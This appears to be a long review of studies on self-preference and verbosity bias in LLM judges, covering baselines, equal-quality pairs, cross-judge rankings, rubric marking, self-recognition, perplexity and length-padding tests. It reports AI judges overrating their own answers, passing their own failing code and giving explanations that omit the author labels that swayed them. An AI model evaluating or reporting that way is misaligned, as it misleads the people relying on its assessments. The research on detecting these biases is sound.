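$$\text{excess} = P(\text{judge picks its own losing answer}) - P(\text{judge picks a substitute's losing answer})$$

with the reference answer as the alternative both times. If there are several substitutes, the second term is their average.

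Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, including both of those above, on 37,448 evaluation pairs. The effect on the size finding was dramatic. These are their figures for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, always against Llama 3.1 70B:

| Judge size (billions of parameters) | Votes for own losing answer | Excess over other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
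| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 35.8% | 3.3 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judges look the most biased in the middle column but show no bias in the last one, because they voted almost at random. The 32-billion-parameter judge made the fewest bad votes, but more than half of them depended on the answer being its own.

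Two figures summarise the whole study. The first is that 51% of the earlier results remain statistically significant. A "result" here is one judge on one dataset, and 28 of the 54 in the main table pass. The second is 89.6%, which is easy to misread. In their abstract, Roytburg and colleagues write as if the surviving results carried 89.6% of all self-preference. But their introduction attributes that share to the judges' uncertainty, and their conclusion puts the part above the baseline at only 10.4%. (In the lay summary by Roytburg and colleagues, 89.6% becomes the share of instances without true self-preference, which doesn't fit with half of the results staying significant.)

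So earlier studies greatly overstated the size of self-preference, but in about half the cases they were right that it existed. The 10.4% is too low for those cases because it appears to be an average over all judges, including some that voted for their own losing answers less often than for other models' losing answers, which offsets some of the bias in others. Among the 28 results that stay significant, the average reduction is about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the original figure. Some of the remaining biases are large. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers.

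One weakness of the test is that strong judges make few errors, so the MATH500 result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only about 20 questions. A more serious weakness is that two answers that both lost to a third are not necessarily equally bad. This matters little in mathematics but a lot in summarization, where GPT-4 favoured its own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' losing summaries. The substitutes included Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, both newer than GPT-4, and their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

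A judge may also vote for an answer because the judge made the same mistake. If it wrongly calculated 12, it will tend to accept any solution that ends in 12. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar, though noisier.

The new baseline also weakens the evidence for a proposed remedy, having judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges who did this favored their own wrong answers less often, and least often when the reasoning was long. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step version with their baseline, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen judges favored their own answers more. Perhaps reasoning mostly makes a judge better at the task, which reduces bad votes of every kind without reducing its bias toward its own answers.

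### Pairs of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare only answers of similar quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote no answers, scored every answer out of ten, and two answers to the same prompt counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models. The researchers measured how often each judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge picked a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

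Eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured other models, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly picked its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs, 30.7 percentage points above its baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, 22.9 points below its baseline.

A model's ability to judge or write answers well did not predict how fair it was as a judge. Yang and colleagues also gave the 20 judges pairs with an obvious difference in quality (at least 2.5 points), and 13 picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those 13, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly favoured other models' answers, and three were roughly neutral. Results were just as mixed for models that wrote high-scoring answers. DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote some of the best answers and was nearly neutral as a judge, while LongCat wrote strong answers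 and had the largest bias.

One reason to be cautious about the individual figures is that the "equal" pairs may not be equal. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points when scoring the same answer, more than twice the 0.25 threshold for equality. Human experts who grouped 1,000 answers by quality agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels in 79.8% of pairs, although the researchers had deliberately chosen hard cases.

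The other reason is that subtracting the baseline doesn't seem to remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, though Yang and colleagues say it does. When other models wrote both answers, either one can be the designated answer, so a taste for length helps the designated answer as often as it hurts it. The baseline therefore reflects only how often a judge sticks to its choice when the order changes, and it can't exceed 50%. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. That is a real bias by the definition used here, but the remedy would be to correct for length, since hiding the author would do nothing.

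To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues replaced the judge's single verdict with five separate ones, on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the winner. This was meant to make one attractive feature less likely to sway every verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but that average covers only four judges, all chosen for their high bias. LongCat's 69.9% drop accounts for much of it, and the other three improved far less. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes made it slightly worse.

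### The same answer under different judges

A third approach is to have a judge and several outside judges assess the same answer. Because they are all assessing the same answer, any difference between their verdicts must come from the judges. This approach requires neither an answer key nor pairs of equally good answers.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used this design on recent models. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. The measure of bias is the average rank an answer gets from the seven other judges minus the rank it gets from its own author:

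$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

Here r is the rank that one judge (first subscript) gives to the answer to question q by model j.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. Its published win rate implies that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

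The study also shows that simpler measures can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of rival answers, but most of that was justified, since the other judges also ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of rival answers, but that was still 0.32 places higher than the other judges ranked them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the outside judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places too high. Terra seems to be a strict marker in general, and strictness lowers scores without affecting ranks.

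However, a judge can't rank an answer above first, so Claude Opus 5 could have shown a bias of about 1.0 at most, and it showed 0.97. Its fourth place among the eight judges therefore doesn't mean that it was less biased than the GPT models. The outside judges also included each model's close relative, so if relatives favour each other, the true bias is somewhat larger than measured.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured family preference in much the same way, using older open models that never scored their own answers. The obvious measure, which compares how often a judge supports its own family's answers with how often it supports other answers, correlated with answer quality at 0.95 across the four families. It gave Qwen, which wrote the best answers, a bias of 16.0 points, and Yi, a Chinese model family that wrote the worst, a bias of −0.4.

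Awuni and colleagues then held the answers fixed and changed the judge. The Qwen judge supported Qwen answers 62.0% of the time, and the other judges supported them 54.4% of the time, a difference of 7.6 points. The Yi judge supported Yi answers 49.7% of the time, and the other judges supported them 42.1% of the time, also a difference of 7.6 points. The two families therefore had the same bias, although they had looked completely different. Llama and Gemma had biases of 3.4 and 8.4 points. On a subset of pairs where two human annotators agreed on a verdict, adding that verdict to the analysis barely changed the family effect.

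Two studies from 2026 found no self-preference with related methods. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models repeatedly pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so that none of them wrote any text. All ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated them among the best. After corrections for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average bias across all ten was 0.18 points. Without two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, it was 0.003. The remaining judges still varied a good deal, so the near-zero average may hide some that favoured their own selections and some that underrated them.

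The other null result comes from *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026). A judge scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the consensus of three other judges. Only one model judged its own work, and the researchers note that they could have missed a small effect.

The answers in these two experiments differed little in length, and in the first, the models didn't choose the wording either. Ansari and colleagues let the models write freely and found a large bias in every judge. The contrast suggests that much of self-preference comes from length and wording, although the studies also differ in their tasks and models.

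### Marking against a rubric

Pombal and colleagues tested whether giving a judge a list of specific criteria limits its favouritism, using criteria that a program can check. Some came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". Others came from LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is whether a piece of code passes a particular test. The same twelve models wrote and marked the answers.

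On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges passed their own failing responses more often than those of unrelated models, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On LiveCodeBench, it was clear for most judges. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as an unrelated model's. The ratio is so high partly because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct and it rarely passed other models' failing code.

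Errors in a strong model's code may simply be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often all 12 judges marked them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest. This control can't rule out a shared misunderstanding, because if GPT-5 misread a problem when writing the code, it would probably misread it again when marking. It would then overrate its code without favoring it for being its own, but the score would be just as wrong.

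On IFEval, self-preference was much weaker with rubrics than in pairwise comparison, and about as strong as when the judge gave a single overall score. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced it further but did not remove it. Dropping the criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced it. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, however, general criteria such as accuracy and completeness made almost no difference. The judges favoured themselves by 1.26 places without the criteria and 1.22 with them.

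On HealthBench, whose medical criteria often call for judgment, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9, after a correction for general leniency. Both Llama models, however, judged their own failures more strictly than those of unrelated models. A difference of a few points can change the ranking of leading models.

Judges favoured their own answers more on negative criteria, which deduct points, than on positive ones. The bias was larger still for certain topics, including communication, global health and when to refer a patient to emergency care, where an overrated answer could do real harm. Criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, produced comparatively little bias.

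### Limits of answer keys and LLM gold judges

An answer key is the most reliable standard in these studies, but it covers only the final result, not whether the explanation is clear, complete or suited to the reader. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to open-ended tasks, because the same model does the judging and even an essay contains facts that can be right or wrong. The rubric study gives some reason for doubt. GPT-5's self-preference ratio was 20 on code and 1.5 on HealthBench. Llama 4 Maverick's was 1.3 on code, a mild self-preference, and 0.7 on HealthBench, the reverse. A judge that passes a test on mathematics or code may still need a separate test for medical advice.

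On open-ended tasks, most of these studies used other LLMs for the gold judgment. If those LLMs share some of the judge's bias, subtracting their verdicts removes that part of the bias along with differences in quality, and the bias looks smaller than it is. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models that were also among the judges under test, and they acknowledge that this understates self-preference.

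A larger panel doesn't remove such shared preferences. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example from outside quality scoring. LLM judges' ratings of other models' behavior tended to match those models' descriptions of themselves, while human ratings of the same samples did not.

Checks against human judgment are therefore important, but so far they are limited. The gold panel in *Beyond the Surface* agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Its overall win rate for the stronger model was closer to theirs, at 66% against 63%, because many of the errors cancelled out. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review when they published. Their data show that GPT-5.6 Sol and seven other judges differ by three places in how they rank its medical answers, but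 they don't show which ranking a doctor would agree with.

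## Experiments on why a judge favours its own text

A judge could favour its own text for at least three reasons. It may recognise the text as its own and reward it for that. The text may be familiar because its wording is close to what the judge would have produced. Or the judge may reward a feature, such as length, in anyone's writing, and its own writing has more of that feature.

If recognition is the cause, a judge that gets better at identifying its own text should favour it more, and a judge that misattributes its text to another source should stop favouring it. If familiarity is the cause, the judge should also favour predictable text by other models, and it should score two equally good and equally predictable answers the same, whoever wrote them. If a general preference for length is the cause, the judge should also give other models' longer answers higher scores, and its self-preference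 should disappear among answers of equal length.

Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity. For an answer made of n tokens (words or parts of words), the formula is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid q, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token w, given the question q and the answer so far. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Models write by picking tokens they consider likely, so a model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it.

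The three causes can overlap. For example, a judge might recognise its own answers by their length. An experiment that equalises length would then remove a clue to authorship as well as a feature the judge rewards.

### Training judges to recognise their own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, which newer models have since replaced, could recognise their own text. The models summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human-written summaries. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by people. The researchers used one prompt to ask which summary was better and another to ask which one the model had written.

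Before any special training, GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and it rarely labelled any summary as its own, even when it had written it.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, with the correct answer to the authorship question. On the other 500 articles, recognition rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly in line with it. Training on one news collection had a similar effect on results for the other. As controls, the researchers trained models to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels. These models showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference, which Panickssery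 and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning itself had not created the link.

This is evidence that recognition can cause self-preference, but it doesn't show that recognition is the cause in an ordinary judge. The authorship and quality prompts have nearly the same layout, and both ask for "1" or "2" as the answer. A model trained to pick its own summary may keep doing so when the question changes. Panickssery and colleagues also say that their experiments cannot fully validate the causal claim.

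The experiment had no human ratings of the summaries either, so some of the preference may have been deserved. But when two models judged the same pairs, their average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 1. If they had applied the same standards, the sum would have been exactly 1. So on some pairs each model preferred its own summary, and at most one of them can have been right.

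### Recognition without special training

Later researchers disagreed about how well models recognise their own text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), each of ten models judged whether it had written a given text. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and most of the models did worse. When they had to name which of the ten had written a text, their accuracy was close to the 10% expected by chance.

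St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, traced much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models recognised their own text more accurately when they compared two texts than when they saw one, and accuracy varied a lot with the kind of text.

They also found that models tend to claim whichever text they rate higher as their own. Models recognised their own text almost perfectly against much weaker models, but did worse than chance against stronger ones. In pairs, how often a model claimed its own text closely tracked how often it rated that text higher (R² between 0.61 and 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). So a judge may prefer a text first and then identify it as its own, rather than the other way around.

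Panickssery and colleagues tried to rule out one form of reverse causation. They checked whether fine-tuning had improved the models' summaries, which would have justified the preference, and found that judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training. This check doesn't rule out that a judge uses quality as a clue to authorship.

Models still seem to recognise their own text to some extent after allowing for quality. St. Amand and colleagues used ratings from a public leaderboard based on human votes to estimate how accurately each model would recognise its own text against that of an equally strong rival. In pairs, the estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations, and clearly above it for 17. They also repeated the training experiment with three newer models. Learning to recognise their own text raised the rate at which the models preferred it by a median of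 25 percentage points in pairs and 7 points for single texts. The training could also make a model rank its own answers higher on AlpacaEval. This partly addresses the concern about prompt layout, because ranking many answers is a different task from picking one of two.

### Familiar text

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour their own text because of its familiarity. They first measured self-preference in eight early judges, using 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference, 0.520, was the highest score of the eight, and three weaker models had slightly negative scores.

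The bias score of 0.520 may be much too high, because people make mistakes and GPT-4's answers were usually better (people preferred them in 88% of these pairs). Suppose that GPT-4's answer is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and that people pick the wrong answer 10% of the time. They would prefer the other answer in 180 pairs, correctly in 90 and by mistake in 90. An unbiased judge that always picked the better answer would agree with them in 50% of those pairs and in 99% of the 820 pairs where they preferred GPT-4's answer, so its bias score would be 0.49.

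To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity and counted how often judges and people chose each answer. They used only the six open models because they could not get the token probabilities needed to calculate perplexity for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Four of the six favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For those four, the pattern was similar whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer, so authorship seemed to add little once perplexity was equal.

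The main weakness is that the analysis leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias. The researchers added several Llama models, which also favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, but had no human verdicts on those models' own answers. The judges may also have been responding to something other than low perplexity, since fluent, conventional answers are easy to predict and may also be what the judges were trained to favour.

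Awuni and colleagues found a similar link between model families. On average, judges gave the tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability that they gave the tokens in other families' answers. After controls for quality and length, a judge's odds of supporting an answer were about 35% higher if the answer came from its own family. When the researchers added predictability to the regression, the figure fell to about 12%, which was still statistically significant. They warn against treating the drop as the share of the effect that familiarity causes, since something else could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated. They suggest settling the question by changing how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed.

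Evidence also suggests that models process their own text differently even when nobody asks them who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports the entropy of five chat models, or how uncertain they were about the next token, as they read answers by each of the five. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own text than any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion, which is like choosing among 10% to 33% fewer equally likely tokens. The trend with size fits the earlier finding that larger Qwen judges had more self-preference once random voting was removed, but nobody has shown that one causes the other.

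### Length, perplexity and recognition in one dataset

Pombal and colleagues looked at all three explanations in their rubric study. They recalculated their self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, for answers grouped by length, by perplexity, and by whether the judge claimed them as its own.

| Benchmark | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Judge claims the answer | Judge disowns the answer |
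|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench (medical chat) | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 0.90 | 5.32 | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |

The length columns cover all 12 judges, including GPT-5, whose overall ratio on code is 20. The other columns cover only the nine open-weight judges, so we can't conclude from the figures of 5.32 for length and 1.88 for recognition that length matters more.

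The link between recognition and self-preference was clearest on code. When judges identified their own failing code as theirs, they wrongly passed it more often than unrelated models' failing code, and when they labelled it as not theirs, they wrongly passed it less often. On IFEval, the ratio between these error rates did not differ detectably between the two cases. Pombal and colleagues read this as support for the recognition hypothesis, but a judge's assessment of the code's quality could produce the same result. A judge that misses a bug will pass the code, and may also identify the code as its own because it rates it highly.

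The perplexity result counts against familiarity as a full explanation. If only familiarity mattered, the ratio would be 1 among equally predictable answers, but on code it was 1.48 in the most predictable quarter. But the test is fairly coarse. The judge's own answers may be the most predictable ones within that quarter, and too few of them fell in the other quarters to give reliable ratios.

On code, self-preference was far higher for long answers than for short ones. It rose slightly with length on HealthBench and not at all on IFEval. The researchers grouped each judge's own answers by length, but they don't make clear whether the comparison answers were equally long. If they weren't, the rise on code may mean only that faults in long code are harder to find.

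Other studies are therefore a better guide to whether self-preference persists at matched length. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues added length to their regression on human scores, their estimates of self-preference barely changed. Awuni and colleagues also included length in their regression, and the family effect did not shrink. Panickssery and colleagues limited differences in length by asking for a single sentence of at most 30 words for XSUM and three or four lines of under 20 words each for CNN/DailyMail, and the models still favoured their own summaries. Length is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it could matter much more when models are free to write several paragraphs.

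Equalising the length of answers may also make self-recognition harder. St. Amand and colleagues cite earlier work in which Llama 3 8B became worse at recognising its own text after researchers made the answers similar in length.

### A preference for model text in general

Some apparent self-preference may be a preference for text written by any LLM. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small judges, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters, choose between human and LLM summaries. They kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for summaries of about 100 words. They then scored each LLM summary from 0 to 1 on how many words and short phrases it shared with the human one.

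Judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. They chose the LLM summary most often when it had little in common with the human one. As the overlap grew, they increasingly chose by position, picking the first summary in both orders or the last in both orders. For one Mistral judge, the share of clear choices for the LLM summary fell below 25% once the overlap passed 0.5. The pattern held for all but the smallest judge, even when the LLM summaries came from a model with only 1 billion parameters.

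Self-recognition can't explain a preference for other models' summaries, and length probably can't either. That leaves familiarity, some other feature of model writing, or better quality. Fang and colleagues did not have people rate the summaries, so we can't rule out that the LLM versions were better. The fading preference doesn't show which explanation is right, because any preference, fair or unfair, should weaken as two texts become more alike.

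*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds no detectable preference among judges in earlier work on "AI-AI bias" for their own model's text beyond this general preference for model-written text. Its review of the wider evidence describes self-preference as real but small, variable between models and due largely to style. This fits the Mayo Clinic results, in which judges from Google and Meta preferred the GPT-4 bot's replies at least as much as GPT-4o did.

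### Changing only the stated author

Panickssery and colleagues also tested recognition by labelling the summaries with their sources and then swapping the labels, leaving the text unchanged. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary carried their own label. The swap made no clear difference for either model on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either dataset.

Chae and colleagues ran a larger test on ten recent models, using the sets of story elements described earlier. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs, each containing one of the judge's own selections and one by another model. The judge had scored the two almost equally without being told the source. It then scored both selections in each pair three times under the label "your own selection" and three times under "another language model", neither of which named a specific model.

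The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, compared with the other label. The true source of the selection made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label than under the other. Six raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly raised scores under the "own" label, GPT-5.5 mainly lowered them under the other label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both, but less under the "own" label.

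The effect also appeared in research proposals that another model had rewritten in a common style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12, so general leniency cannot fully explain the effect. The judges may have learned to associate LLM research ideas, or their own, with novelty and impracticality.

Chae and colleagues argue that their results support recognition, rather than familiarity, as the explanation for self-preference. Without labels, judges showed no clear self-preference on average, even though each model's choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. A judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, so familiarity should have produced a preference. The argument is weak, because every selection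 used the same ready-made sentences in shuffled order, and the researchers did not measure perplexity. Liking a set of story ideas also differs from finding a sequence of words predictable.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested labels that did not mention the judge. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when it was labelled "human" and the second "LLM", and 62% of the time when the labels were swapped. For Gemini, the figures were 83% and 61%. The shifts for the everyday questions were only 4 and 6 points, which could easily be noise with 100 pairs. Attributing an answer to a human expert rather than an unknown author had a larger effect on GPT-4o, of 18 points.

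None of the judges' written explanations mentioned the labels. They cited clarity or completeness instead, so asking a judge to explain its verdict would not have exposed the problem.

These results show that a label effect is different from a preference among unlabelled answers. LLM judges often prefer model text to human text when the source isn't given, yet these two judges marked stories down when they were labelled "LLM". A judge can favour certain wording without being told who wrote it, and a label can add associations with expertise or reputation that are unrelated to the text.

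For recognition to cause self-preference in unlabelled answers, the judge has to work out which answers are its own and then reward them. As a rough model, the resulting bias is

$$B_{rec} = (h - f)\,L$$

where h is the share of its own answers that the judge takes for its own, f is the share of other models' answers that it takes for its own, and L is the extra score it gives to an answer it believes it wrote. The labelling experiment measures L. If L is 0.43 points and a judge claims 60% of its own answers and 40% of everyone else's, recognition adds only about 0.09 points. If it can't tell them apart, h equals f, and recognition adds nothing however large L is.

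When Ansari and colleagues told judges which model had written each medical answer, the bias fell by about 8%. By the same reasoning, it should have risen, because the judges no longer had to guess. The judges were therefore favouring their own answers for some reason that didn't depend on knowing the author, so the obvious precaution of hiding authors' names would not have helped. The result is hard to reconcile with the 0.43-point effect, but "your own selection" is a clearer cue than a model's name. A judge may not know its exact name, and the reputations of famous models may also influence it.

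In *The Unreliable Judges*, the six LLMs couldn't reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written a response. A judge that recognised its own answers should at least have identified those as AI-written, even if it confused other models' text with human text. Panickssery and colleagues also found that models could tell their own summaries from human ones more easily than from other models'. So explicit recognition is unlikely to be the main cause of the strong self-preference in *The Unreliable Judges*.

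## Tests of whether length alone raises a score

The correlation between length and the LLMs' scores in *The Unreliable Judges* is a reason to suspect verbosity bias, but it can't establish that bias, because longer answers often contain more useful information. For example, when asked what to do about a child's fever, one model may write three sentences about rest and fluids, while another adds the symptoms that call for a doctor. A judge would be right to prefer the longer answer in that case.

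Suppose a judge's score S is the answer's true quality Q plus an undeserved bonus of b points for every 100 words of length L. Suppose also that, in the answers under study, quality itself changes by c points for every 100 words. Then

$$S = Q + bL, \qquad \text{slope of } S \text{ on } L = b + c$$

If b is 0.1 and c is 0.3, scores rise by 0.4 points per 100 words, and three quarters of that rise is deserved. In a collection where the longer answers ramble and c is −0.1, the same judge's scores show no correlation with length, even though the judge is still biased. A fair judge's scores can also correlate strongly with length when longer answers are better, so the correlation alone doesn't show whether a judge is biased.

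*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found that length alone largely predicts which answer is labeled "better" on two benchmarks for judges, LLMBar and RewardBench 2, but is close to neutral on a third, JudgeBench. The researchers fitted a model to correct judges' verdicts. On LLMBar, the model raised agreement with the human labels by 0.32 when it could use length and by 0.08 when it couldn't. The researchers set the larger figure aside because it mostly reflected how the benchmark was built.

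The way around this is to edit an answer so that its length changes and its content doesn't.

### The repeated-list test of 2023

In an early test, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A list of five items became a list of ten, with every point made twice. A judge failed if it preferred the repetitive answer to the original.

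Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers (21 of 23), and GPT-4 failed on 8.7% (2 of 23). All three judges called a tie on two identical answers, so Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 could recognise an exact copy but mostly not a paraphrase. The gap between them and GPT-4 is too wide to be chance, even with only 23 answers.

The edit was crude, since a careful reader immediately notices an answer that repeats everything. Padding in real answers is more often an extra example, a caveat or a closing summary, and GPT-4's good result doesn't show how it would have handled those. The test was also lenient, because a judge could pass by calling a tie, even though the repetitive answer was clearly worse.

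### Padding and truncation in 2026

*Judging the Judges* used subtler padding and added a control. The padding test covers 50 questions, ten each in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178, that was supposed to elaborate without new facts. The judge could choose either one or call a tie. The bias score is

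$$b_{verb} = P(\text{picks the longer}) - P(\text{picks the shorter})$$

so a judge that always calls a tie scores 0, and one that picks the longer answer 70% of the time and the shorter 30% scores +0.40.

The control has 25 pairs. Each contains a thorough answer, 485 words on average, and the same answer cut at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length. Here the longer answer is more complete, so accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks it.

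| Judge | Padding score | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

The tests ran between April and June 2025, and all five models now have successors.

The truncated-answer control matters most for Claude and GPT-4o. A padding score near zero can mean that a judge wasn't swayed by the padding, but a judge that couldn't tell the answers apart, or that chose at random, would also score near zero. Such a judge would often pick truncated answers, and Claude and GPT-4o almost never did. Together, the tests support the conclusion that both judges rewarded extra content but not extra words.

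The control is less informative for the other three judges. A judge that chose only by length would also pick every complete answer, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro recognises completeness. Comparing the two tests gives some indirect evidence that it does. The longer answer was about 2.8 times as long as the shorter one in the padding test and 2.7 times as long in the truncation test. If only relative length mattered, Gemini should have picked the longer answer about equally often in both, but it did so every time in the truncation test and roughly 70% of the time in the padding test (assuming few ties). Something besides length probably contributed, although the gap in words was also larger in the truncation test, and a text that stops early may just look unfinished.

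With 50 pairs and no ties, the 95% margin of error on a padding score is between 0.25 and 0.28. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are therefore clearly above zero, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline. Claude favored the shorter answer by a net six pairs, which could easily be noise, so saying that it showed no preference for padding is safer than saying that it prefers short answers.

The padding pairs also have a flaw. In 16 of the 50, Gemini's expansion came out shorter than the base answer. The scores go by actual length, so for about a third of the pairs they record a preference for the longer original over a shorter rewrite, which isn't quite a preference for padding. (One of the paper's listed claims is still that all five judges favoured the shorter answer. The corrected figures contradict it.)

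Longer answers may also contain more formatting. *Judging the Judges* gave the judges the same content as plain prose and as markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to 1, four of the five judges favoured markdown by 0.40 to 0.76, and GPT-4o favoured it by 0.10. Every judge except Llama favoured markdown more than it favoured length. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges other than GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. An expanded answer with more headings and bullets than the original could win because of its formatting, so a padding test has to keep the formatting fixed to isolate the effect of length.

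Neither test shows whether length can make a judge choose a wrong answer over a right one. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) has a test design for this, which uses JudgeBench pairs in which one answer is better. GPT-4o expands only the worse answer to about 1.5 times its length, using redundant phrasing and restated examples but no new claims. A drop in accuracy could come from the judge's preference for length, but it could also come from a preference for GPT-4o's style, because the better answer keeps its original wording. Having GPT-4o rewrite both answers but lengthen only the worse one would rule out style as an explanation.

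### Why estimates of verbosity bias disagree

Two other studies from 2026 differ sharply on the size of the bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They found a verbosity bias below 0.011 for every judge, and recommend that routine validation stop emphasizing verbosity bias when judges use a standard pairwise prompt. *Auditing the Judge*, by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, found that GPT-4o changed its verdict in 36.6% of tests when the researchers altered the length of an answer, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026).

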